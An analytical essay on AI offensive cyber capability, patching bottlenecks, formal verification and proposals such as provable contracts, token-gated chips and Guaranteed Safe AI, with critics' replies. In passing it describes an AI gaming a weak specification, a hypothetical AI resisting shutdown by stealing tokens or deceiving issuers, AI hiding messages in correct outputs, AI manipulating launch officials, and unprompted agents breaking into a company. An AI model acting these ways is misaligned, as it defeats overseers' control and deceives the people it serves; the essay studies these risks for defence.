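Suppose a program misbehaves on one of the 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit input. A million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the fault, and ordinary users may not run into it for years. An attacker who reads the code and works out the value can trigger the fault every time. If a program has twenty equally common faults, fixing ten halves the accidents, but an attacker may need only one of the ten that remain.

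In 2013 Omohundro predicted that autonomous systems could discover even more sophisticated security holes than human attackers do. He thought motivated systems of this kind would probably cause enormous damage if they had access to the internet as it was then.

### Testing the prediction in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested part of this prediction. In its simpler tests, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single target. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached about the same level. In a later comparison on expert tasks, it averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*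 reports.

Attacks on real networks take many steps across several machines, so AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practicing attacks. It estimates that one range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The range was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

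AISI tracks how quickly models are improving by the length of the tasks they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, and it had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

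According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models had done so by December. The range simulates a company doing confidential research. It has much stronger protection than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs for the two Astra models.

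| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that an infrastructure fault cut short |
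| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost \$168, compared with 42.6 hours and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra. But the test was easier than an attack on a well-run company, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield, though the models still had no passwords.

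Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He added that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

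OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, Critical, in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model with this rating can, if suitably equipped, find new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as after release. The safeguards during development matter more for Omohundro's purposes, because a system could attack its own developer before it is released.

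This evidence supports most of Omohundro's prediction. AI can now find and exploit flaws on its own, quickly and for less than a human expert's daily fee. It is less certain whether AI finds subtler flaws than the best human attackers do. When Anthropic (2026) launched Mythos Preview, it claimed only that models can surpass "all but the most skilled humans", and it has an interest in making its product sound powerful. People also told the models in these tests to attack, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were not told to.

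### Languages that prevent memory errors

Engineers can prevent a whole class of error, prove that a component has no errors of a specified kind, or find and repair errors one at a time. Preventing a whole class of error is the cheapest approach for new software.

Memory errors are the best-known class of software vulnerability. Suppose a C program reserves 20 bytes for a visitor's name, and the next byte in memory records whether the visitor is an administrator. If the program copies a 21-letter name without checking its length, the last letter overwrites that record. This is called a *buffer overflow*. An attacker who can choose the letter might become an administrator.

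A *memory-safe language* prevents this. Java checks the length while the program runs and stops the copy. Rust makes similar checks and also requires each piece of data to have a single owner. Its compiler rejects a program in which one part could change data while another is using it. This rules out the simplest kind of race condition, in which two parts of a program write to the same memory at once. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in marked sections of the code, so reviewers know where to look hardest.

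Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors. As Google wrote new parts of Android in memory-safe languages, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, even though much old C and C++ code was still in use. Google explained that most flaws are in recent code, because people gradually find and fix those in older code.

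If that is right, companies can get most of the benefit without rewriting everything. But AI models have recently found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs, so old code may have been searched less thoroughly than Google's explanation suggests. A memory-safe language also can't fix a missing password check.

In 2025, Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed a "Great Refactor" of old code, in which a new organization would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source software into Rust by 2030. Whether their budget of about \$100 million, or only \$1 a line, is enough depends mainly on the checking, because the translation has to do everything other programs rely on the original to do, including things its programmers never wrote down. In 2024, DARPA had started its own program to automate translation from C to Rust.

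### Proving the most important components

Proofs can rule out much more than memory errors, but they have been far more expensive. The first proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years for 7,500 lines of code. At an assumed \$200,000 per person-year, that is about \$290 per line, and proving 100 million lines correct at the same rate would cost \$29 billion. The cost would be higher if the effort grows faster than the length of the software, as Heiser found.

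DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, avoided most of this cost by verifying only selected components. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and then of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter. They used seL4 to separate the programs that had to work from those they didn't trust, such as the one that handled the helicopter's camera. Professional attackers were given full control of the camera's compartment but couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight. The drone that hackers failed to take over at a conference in 2021 also came from this work.

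An attacker can still take over the camera. The method limits how far an intruder gets, so it works best when engineers can separate the critical functions from the rest, as in a helicopter, which can fly without its camera. It is harder to apply to an office computer, because the user wants the browser, email and documents to exchange files all day, and every exchange is a possible route for an attack.

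Computer makers have long had a financial reason to use proofs. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro gave the example of Intel, which started to verify its hardware formally after losing \$475 million because its Pentium processor made mistakes in division. Proofs have probably looked less worthwhile for software because a software company can send its customers a correction to install, whereas a faulty processor is expensive to replace.

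### Finding and repairing flaws automatically

The AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition that ended in August 2025, tested whether machines could find and repair flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs. In the final, seven teams' systems found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost \$152 on average. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech, won the first prize of \$4 million.

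These results are impressive for the price, but a patch for software in daily use has to go through more steps than one in a competition. A *maintainer*, the person responsible for an open-source program, has to confirm the flaw, check that the patch doesn't break anything and release a new version. Then every user has to install it.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much these later steps matter. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 so that organizations that maintain critical software could search their code for flaws with Mythos Preview before attackers had a similar model. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send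 reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

As of October, the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own searches found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* counts just over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the total. The partners' figures come from only 33 organizations, so the true numbers could be much higher.

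Progress on open-source software looks slower. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck tracks the public list in which Anthropic records its findings. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he reports that the list grew from 26,153 findings to 37,966 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217. He calls this a "staggering failure".

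That seems too harsh, partly because the list is incomplete. Garrity himself counted 442 published flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic, twice as many as the list marks as fixed. VulnCheck also sells information about vulnerabilities, so it competes for some of the same customers. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also found the data suspicious and criticized Anthropic for withholding details.

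The quality of the reports is another problem. Outside security firms and Anthropic carefully checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 published reports from another Anthropic service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones, and had nine still to assess.

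Repairs go faster when the people who receive a report own the code and have paid staff. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Anthropic has since said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patched software to users. Funding maintainers would probably help more at this point than more reports would.

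### AI that writes programs with proofs

AI could also make proofs less work to produce. In *vericoding*, a person supplies a formal specification, and the AI writes a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. A benchmark from September 2025, which Tegmark helped create, contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf language models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use.

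The scores differ partly because Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, while a Lean proof usually has to contain more of them. On the narrower task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, success rates rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. All these scores are more than a year old and come from models well behind the current ones, so they are best treated as a lower bound.

Most of the benchmark problems are small, though, whereas a browser or an operating system has many parts that rely on facts about one another. The work on seL4 showed that a minor change can break invariants throughout a program. If an AI proves 95% of a program's components correct, an attacker can still search the other 5%. But failed attempts take little human time, because the checker rejects bad proofs automatically. Even if each attempt at a component has only a 30% chance of success, ten independent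 attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one valid proof.

### Proving the wrong thing

More attempts can't fix a wrong specification. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts patients by age, but specifies only that the ages in the output must never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the patients in the input. An AI whose training rewards it for passing the checker has an incentive to find the empty-list program first, because it is the easiest to prove correct.

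The omissions behind real accidents are harder to notice than this one. In *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*, Colyer (2017) attributes the safety-related errors to differences between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and to misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. He doubts formal methods would have helped, because they would have stated the same mistaken ideas more precisely, but he grants that writing a formal specification might lead designers to notice a mistake.

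The computer scientists Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that a different programming language would have avoided the Ariane 5 failure, as RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure* recounts. They meant a language in which each routine states the conditions it relies on. The routine that failed would have stated that its input must fit into 16 bits, and someone planning to reuse it could then have compared this condition with Ariane 5's flight path.

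A proof would have required the same condition. With the right flight path, the proof would have failed and shown the engineers the problem before launch. But if they had assumed the rocket would still follow Ariane 4's path, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have exploded. Colyer is right that formal methods can't supply the missing fact, but they can make it much harder to forget that someone has to check it. People who know about rockets have to read the specification to do that, and they will be tempted to let an AI write the specification too.

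### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

In the model by Garfinkel and Dafoe that the previous section described, attackers gain at first when both sides search harder for flaws, but defenders eventually find nearly everything. The model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. Glasswing's record makes it worth dropping that assumption. Let $r$ be the share of the flaws found by defenders that they have also repaired on the machine under attack. With $N$ flaws in total, an attacker's effort of $A$ and a defender's effort of $D$, the attacker can expect to find this many usable flaws:

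$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N - rD}{N}$$

The table gives the results for ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort on each side | All found flaws repaired | Half repaired | One in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 8.19 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

If defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, more searching helps the attacker until every flaw has been found. So AI that makes searching easier for everyone favors defenders only where repairs keep up with discoveries.

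The share that defenders repair depends mostly on the age of the software. A company can search a new program before anyone uses it and fix every flaw it finds, so $r$ can be close to 1. It may also have access to a better model than its attackers do, as Glasswing's partners did. For a program that already runs on millions of machines, the company has to persuade the owners to install an update. Some of those machines control equipment that can stop for maintenance only once a year, and others have manufacturers that no longer exist.

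Attackers and defenders also tend to find the same flaws now that they use similar tools. In Anthropic's list, the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that such overlap would favor the defender, and it does if the defender repairs the flaw first. If the flaw stays open, the overlap makes an attacker more likely to find it too.

For this reason, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, starting in January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but it also gives attackers the details sooner if the maintainers are late. If a patch is ready after two weeks, an office laptop can install it within days and be safe by the deadline. A water plant controller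 that is updated only during yearly maintenance could remain exposed for eleven months after the flaw is published. Anthropic will agree on separate timelines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, but this helps only as long as nobody else finds the flaw.

Attackers seem to have used few of the flaws that Anthropic found. Garrity knew of only two out of 442. This is mildly reassuring, but a defender found these flaws first, and many had a patch by the time they became public. An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw has no reason to disclose it. Engadget mentions that an AI-powered hack shut down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

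Defenders can stop an attack without repairing every flaw by detecting intruders and cutting off the machines those intruders have reached. AISI and the NCSC expect AI to help with this and with strengthening systems in advance, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. Futurescot describes a UK agency's plan for AI that would find and fix problems automatically on a national scale. Parts of the plan still need research, including AI that owners can trust to change live systems safely. An AI with permission to change every critical network in a country would also be an attractive target for attackers, and would need stronger limits than the software it repairs.

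For now, well-funded organizations with modern software may become safer while many others become easier to attack. The NCSC considers this divide almost certain by 2027. After the Zero Energy results, Haigh advised organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. An office can replace an old file server over a weekend, but a water company that disconnects its old controllers may have to send someone to operate every pumping station by hand. Better AI won't reduce that cost much.

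## Hardening laboratories, chips and machines with provable contracts

Repaired software can keep intruders out of a machine, but it doesn't limit what authorized users do with it. Even with flawless software, a DNA synthesizer, which builds strands of DNA from a typed sequence of letters, could make part of a dangerous virus for anyone who typed in the right sequence. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that such machines check every request and carry out only those that meet a formal specification.

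Omohundro published an early version of this idea in his 2014 article *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*. A *smart contract* is a program that many computers run and check together, so that no single party can change its terms. For example, it could pay a farmer automatically when a weather station reports a drought. Omohundro suggested that smart contracts might also help make AI systems follow legal and safety rules. The 2023 paper extends the idea from payments to physical actions.

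### An explicit adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro make explicit the adversary that Omohundro left implicit in 2008, and they call for a "security mindset". An engineer with this mindset asks how someone could make a device fail, rather than the usual question of whether it works. In a comment on the paper, Omohundro wrote that people should treat AGIs as adversaries whether they act on their own or for malicious humans. Tegmark argued in his 2023 talk that trying to prevent harm isn't enough against a superintelligent opponent. He wants the harm to be impossible under the laws of physics.

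Limits built into an AI system can't stop an opponent who has a copy without them. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that when Meta gave academic researchers a powerful language model, someone leaked it within a week. They therefore want safety built into the physical, digital and social infrastructure as well as the AI. They argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so the machines that carry out those actions are a good place for controls.

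They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and releases the virus from drones. The data center's chips would not run an uncertified design program, the laboratory's synthesizer would reject the order, and the drones would not fly. The group would have to get past all of these controls or find machines without them.

### From proof-carrying code to meta-contracts

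The proposal has four main parts. *Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, is software that comes with a proof that it will meet certain specifications when run. The computer that receives the program checks the proof, so its owner doesn't have to trust the sender. The computer can also record which proofs it has checked, so it doesn't have to repeat the check every time the program runs.

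Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful programs of this kind won't be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They want AI to discover useful methods and then turn them into ordinary code. An AI might write the code directly, or a second AI might extract the method from the first one's network. They acknowledge that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can convert all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late.

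*Provably compliant hardware* is a physical device that provably meets its specification. One example is a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that can't run any program without a suitable proof. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks each action against a formal specification before the device performs it, and blocks any action that doesn't comply. Ordinary contracts rely instead on the threat of a court case after someone breaks them.

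A *provable meta-contract* sets rules for creating and changing other contracts. It might require a vote before anyone changes a contract, or require all contracts to comply with local law.

The chess robot could have all four. Its program would carry a proof that it stays within its computing budget, and its chip would not run any version without that proof. A contract would let its arm move only above the board, and a meta-contract would specify whose approval the roboticist needs to extend the arm's range.

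These parts protect people only if an adversary can't easily buy unrestricted machines, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard. They compare it to drug regulation, in which a company must show that its product is safe before selling it, except that the hardware would enforce the rule.

### One order at a DNA synthesizer

Omohundro explained how he would control a synthesizer in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Nora Ammann. A biosafety board, for instance, would draw up a list of allowed sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the synthesizer would check each order against it. With the hardware from the 2023 paper, an order might go through these steps:

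1. The laboratory submits the sequence and a digitally signed permission to make it.
2. A secure chip checks that the signature is genuine and the permission hasn't expired.
3. The chip compares every letter of the sequence with the approved list, after checking that the board signed the list.
4. The chip checks that the machine's sensors report no tampering.
5. If everything is in order, the chip sends the pumps a signed command to make that sequence. The pumps ignore commands without the chip's signature.

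Let $A$ be the approved list and $k$ the permission. The designers then have to prove that for every sequence $s$,

$$\text{make}(s) \;\Rightarrow\; s \in A \,\wedge\, \text{valid}(k, s)$$

The chip rejects a sequence that differs from an approved one by a single letter, or an approved sequence whose permission has expired. An AI that took over the laboratory's ordinary computer could submit any number of orders, but it couldn't sign commands to the pumps. Even if the AI persuaded a technician that an order was urgent, the chip would still reject it.

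This proof requires no biology, because the chip only compares letters. The board has to use biology to decide what goes on the list, and the proof does not show that it decided well. The guarantee also ends when the DNA leaves the machine, since someone could alter it afterward.

An approved list would also get in the way of research. There are about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ possible sequences of 100 letters, and the machine would reject nearly all of them. A biologist would need 300 more approvals to try every one-letter change to an approved sequence of that length, and 44,550 to try every two-letter change.

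A list of forbidden sequences would be much less trouble than a list of permitted ones, because the machine would make anything not on it. But that would include dangerous sequences nobody had thought to list. Engineers could prove that a machine follows either kind of list, so the choice depends on how much research people are willing to delay.

### Tampering and erased keys

The synthesizer's owner might open the case and try to wire the pumps to another computer. To prevent this, the secure chip holds a cryptographic key that it needs to sign commands. The chip erases the key if sensors detect signs of an attack, such as unusual temperatures, electric fields or movement. Engineers call this erasure *zeroization*. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that some devices should also destroy dangerous chemicals or biological materials if someone breaks in.

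They accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, but erasing the device's key keeps the attacker from getting a working one. This changes the earlier calculation of when an attack is worthwhile. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to the attacker and a failed attack is worth nothing. If a successful attack yields a working synthesizer worth 100, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10%. If it yields only a dead machine worth 5, attacking is never worthwhile.

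Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an attacker who wants the machine to stop working could trigger this kind of protection as a *denial-of-service* attack, which stops people from using a system. During an epidemic, someone could disable a vaccine laboratory by heating or shaking its synthesizers until they erased their keys. Accidents would also erase keys. If each of 1,000 machines had one false alarm every ten years, about 100 would lose their keys each year.

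Less sensitive sensors would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro want a precise contract to specify when a device should warn the rest of the network and when it should erase information. For example, a synthesizer could pause and send a warning if it gets too warm, and erase the key only if someone opens the case. Owners would need a way to get a new key after a false alarm. Attackers might find it easier to deceive the people who issue keys than to defeat the sensors.

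A device may already contain a weakness when it arrives. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little at a time until the charge opens a backdoor. As with Thompson's altered compiler, a proof about the original design would not rule out such a change. A provable contract therefore also depends on the factory that made its hardware and on everyone who handled it afterward.

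### What to protect first

Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, where an attack could do the most damage. Next they would protect the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them, and the supply chains those factories need. Controlling this second group would also let people slow the advance of frontier AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people who can order a nuclear launch, but they don't think an AI should have that power either. They cite a report that the code meant to prevent unauthorized launches of US missiles was eight zeros for 15 years. A provable contract would permit each action only under precisely specified conditions. But if the rule were "launch only if three warning systems report an attack", the contract could allow a launch when all three were wrong. For this reason,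 Tegmark and Omohundro also call for research on sensors whose accuracy people can verify.

For chips, they suggest several simpler rules. A chip could be designed not to run a program after an expiry date, or not to work outside a permitted area. It could also require a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, an idea they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them to its chips. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut the project down by withholding new ones.

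On such a chip, the chess robot couldn't stay on just by guarding its socket, because it would shut down unless people kept supplying tokens. It would still have a reason to steal tokens or deceive the people who issue them. How long each token lasts is a compromise. With one-hour tokens, a dangerous system could run for up to an hour after the regulator decided to stop it. But if the regulator's computers failed for more than an hour, every system that relied on them would stop, including any that a hospital needed.

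### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with fifteen other researchers, describes a wider family of approaches. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It also ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

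| Part | What it has to answer | A weak version | A very strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen if the AI did this? | A trained simulator that people can't inspect | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable? | The intuitions of a group of human judges | A formal statement of everything people might want |
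| Verifier | Does the AI meet the specification in this model? | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

The framework also allows guarantees short of certainty, such as a proof that the probability of harm is below some limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how to include doubts about the model. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for $n$ steps if the model is right, and the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system stays safe is then at least

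$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps, but only 37% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes another verification. They also want monitors that compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, and a simpler backup system that can take over.

Like the earlier bound on hardware failures, $\varepsilon$ has to cover a system that deliberately looks for the model's mistakes.

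Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show the value of models over tests alone. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a better theory, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that models can improve safety, but it comes from structures that had to withstand traffic and wind, not an adversary searching for weak points.

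In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, who helped coordinate this work, then discussed the next steps. They began with the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that human-level AI was likely by 2027 and would probably lead to superhuman AI a year or two later. If that is right, researchers don't have decades to build accurate world models, so it matters a great deal which guarantees they can provide without such models.

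### Can anyone prove that DNA is harmless?

Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 paper, answered him and other critics in her post. Dickson's most general objection is that a proof applies only to a simplified model of the world. Ammann replied that an incomplete model can still be reliable if it errs on the side of caution. For example, a model might predict only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true and the machine is safe at any temperature below 50, engineers don't need to know the exact temperature.

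Dickson doubted that this would work for biological harm. According to Ammann, Dickson claimed that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Ammann proposed a smaller calculation to guarantee that a virus can't infect people. Researchers could test each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the pair could help the virus enter. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surfaces, researchers would need to test 30,000 pairs, but each calculation would cover only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. She notes that this cautious test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

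This is a good answer to the claim that researchers must simulate a whole body, but it doesn't show that DNA is "harmless to humans", because the DNA could still code for a toxin or for a virus that destroys crops. The test also needs a model that never overlooks a way into a cell. Ammann sketches a larger defense, with antibodies ready for each threat, but concedes that it is beyond current capabilities.

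Dickson also raised the problem of *initial conditions*, the state of everything relevant at the start. Even a perfect theory of physics can't predict what a drug will do to patients without detailed information about their bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that the laws of physics alone aren't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, and say that researchers have to infer the missing facts from data. Ammann added that engineers can set cautious limits without complete data. That works for a temperature, where they know whether a high or low estimate is safer, but it's less clear what a cautious assumption about an unfamiliar protein would be.

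Omohundro's reply avoids most of these problems. In a comment on Ammann's post, he wrote that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to decide which DNA is safe for humans. They wanted to stop AI systems from making sequences outside an approved list. But he and Tegmark had written that AI for designing biochemicals wouldn't produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Critics were right to object to these claims, and Omohundro's approved list is a better proposal.

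Many of the other proposals also have a narrow and a broad version.

| Device | Narrow guarantee | Broad guarantee | What only the broad one has to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesizer | Makes only sequences on the list | Makes nothing harmful to humans | Human biology and what people do with the DNA |
| AI chip | Runs only with a valid token | Never contributes to a dangerous project | The purpose and effects of every program |
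| Drone | Stays out of listed areas | Never hurts anyone | Weather, crowds and other aircraft |
| Computer | Admits only users with valid credentials | Never helps a criminal | The intentions of its users |

The narrow guarantees still involve physical hardware. Dickson asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. Ammann suggested using cryptography to link a proof to a particular device, but agreed that people also have to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

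Inspectors could take some chips apart to look for changes. If one chip in 100 had a hidden backdoor that they could recognize, examining 300 at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if an attacker altered only the ten chips going to a particular laboratory, the inspectors would probably find nothing.

Dickson also expected guarantees about the physical world to hold only for short periods. Ammann replied that short guarantees can be enough. Suppose a delivery drone has an advanced controller and a simple backup that can land it safely from most positions. The engineers only have to check repeatedly that the advanced controller's next couple of moves will leave the drone somewhere the backup can still land it, rather than prove that the controller will fly safely all day. If a move would take the drone outside that region, the backup takes over first. But this doesn't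 work for a synthesizer that has already released a dangerous product, because no backup can undo the release.

### Moving the problem into the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that he says about a million developers use. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks some of its advocates promise too much. He argues that using a world model and a specification only moves the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly which threats matter and why.

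Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They wrote that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model states them openly so that other people can challenge them. That is an advantage if the model is short enough to examine. An outsider can question a rule about signed lists and sensors much more easily than a million lines of simulated biology. Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument about large models, because the proof may give people confidence in assumptions that nobody has properly checked.

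Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the people who fear superintelligence most, take a similar position. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" with "No", because a proof about an AI's behavior fails if people are wrong about how the world works.

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that the networks inside AI models are far too large for anyone to verify, even in models with only a few billion parameters. Omohundro agreed that current methods probably won't work for the largest networks. But he replied in his comment on Ammann's post that a gatekeeper only needs to verify the proof that comes with each solution, not the networks.

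Even a correct solution can contain a hidden message, though. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to sort its patients by age, and ten of them are 40 years old. Those ten can appear in more than 3.6 million correct orders, so the AI could use its choice of order to send nearly 22 bits of information to another program. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. If the hospital specifies that patients of the same age must appear in alphabetical order, and no two of them share a name, the AI can only give that list or refuse, which limits the message to one bit at most.

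This requirement suits sorting much better than conversation, where there is rarely only one correct reply. Ammann grants that the approach isn't promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people will do. She considers it better suited to electrical grids and supply chains, and to AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles. The approach therefore doesn't settle how to stop an AI from manipulating the people it talks to, and Omohundro's first list of limits didn't cover manipulation either.

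Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that people could stay safe by using AI only as a tool that answers questions. Someone could ask the tool what a robot should do next, send its answer to the robot, and repeat the process automatically. The tool would then act as an agent. Omohundro replied that this is why the infrastructure needs protection. A provable contract in the robot would apply to its movements whether a person, a tool or an agent directed them.

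A commenter under Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He added that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if people had a guarantee. He was right to ask for a demonstration, but a proof that depends on a model gives people a good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair, since less than a year had passed and several funded projects were still under way.

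### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded some of those projects. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under Dalrymple's direction. One part funds a language for writing world models, according to Ammann. The language is meant to represent both ordinary probabilities and cases in which people can't say how likely something is. This could help with unfamiliar proteins, since a model could allow for every possibility that researchers haven't ruled out. But a model that allows for too much would reject nearly everything.

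DNA screening already provides a simple, narrow guarantee, though usually without a proof. Many suppliers compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences. In 2024 the US government adopted a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. The checks covered stretches of 200 DNA letters and were due to cover stretches as short as 50 from October 2026. But in May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

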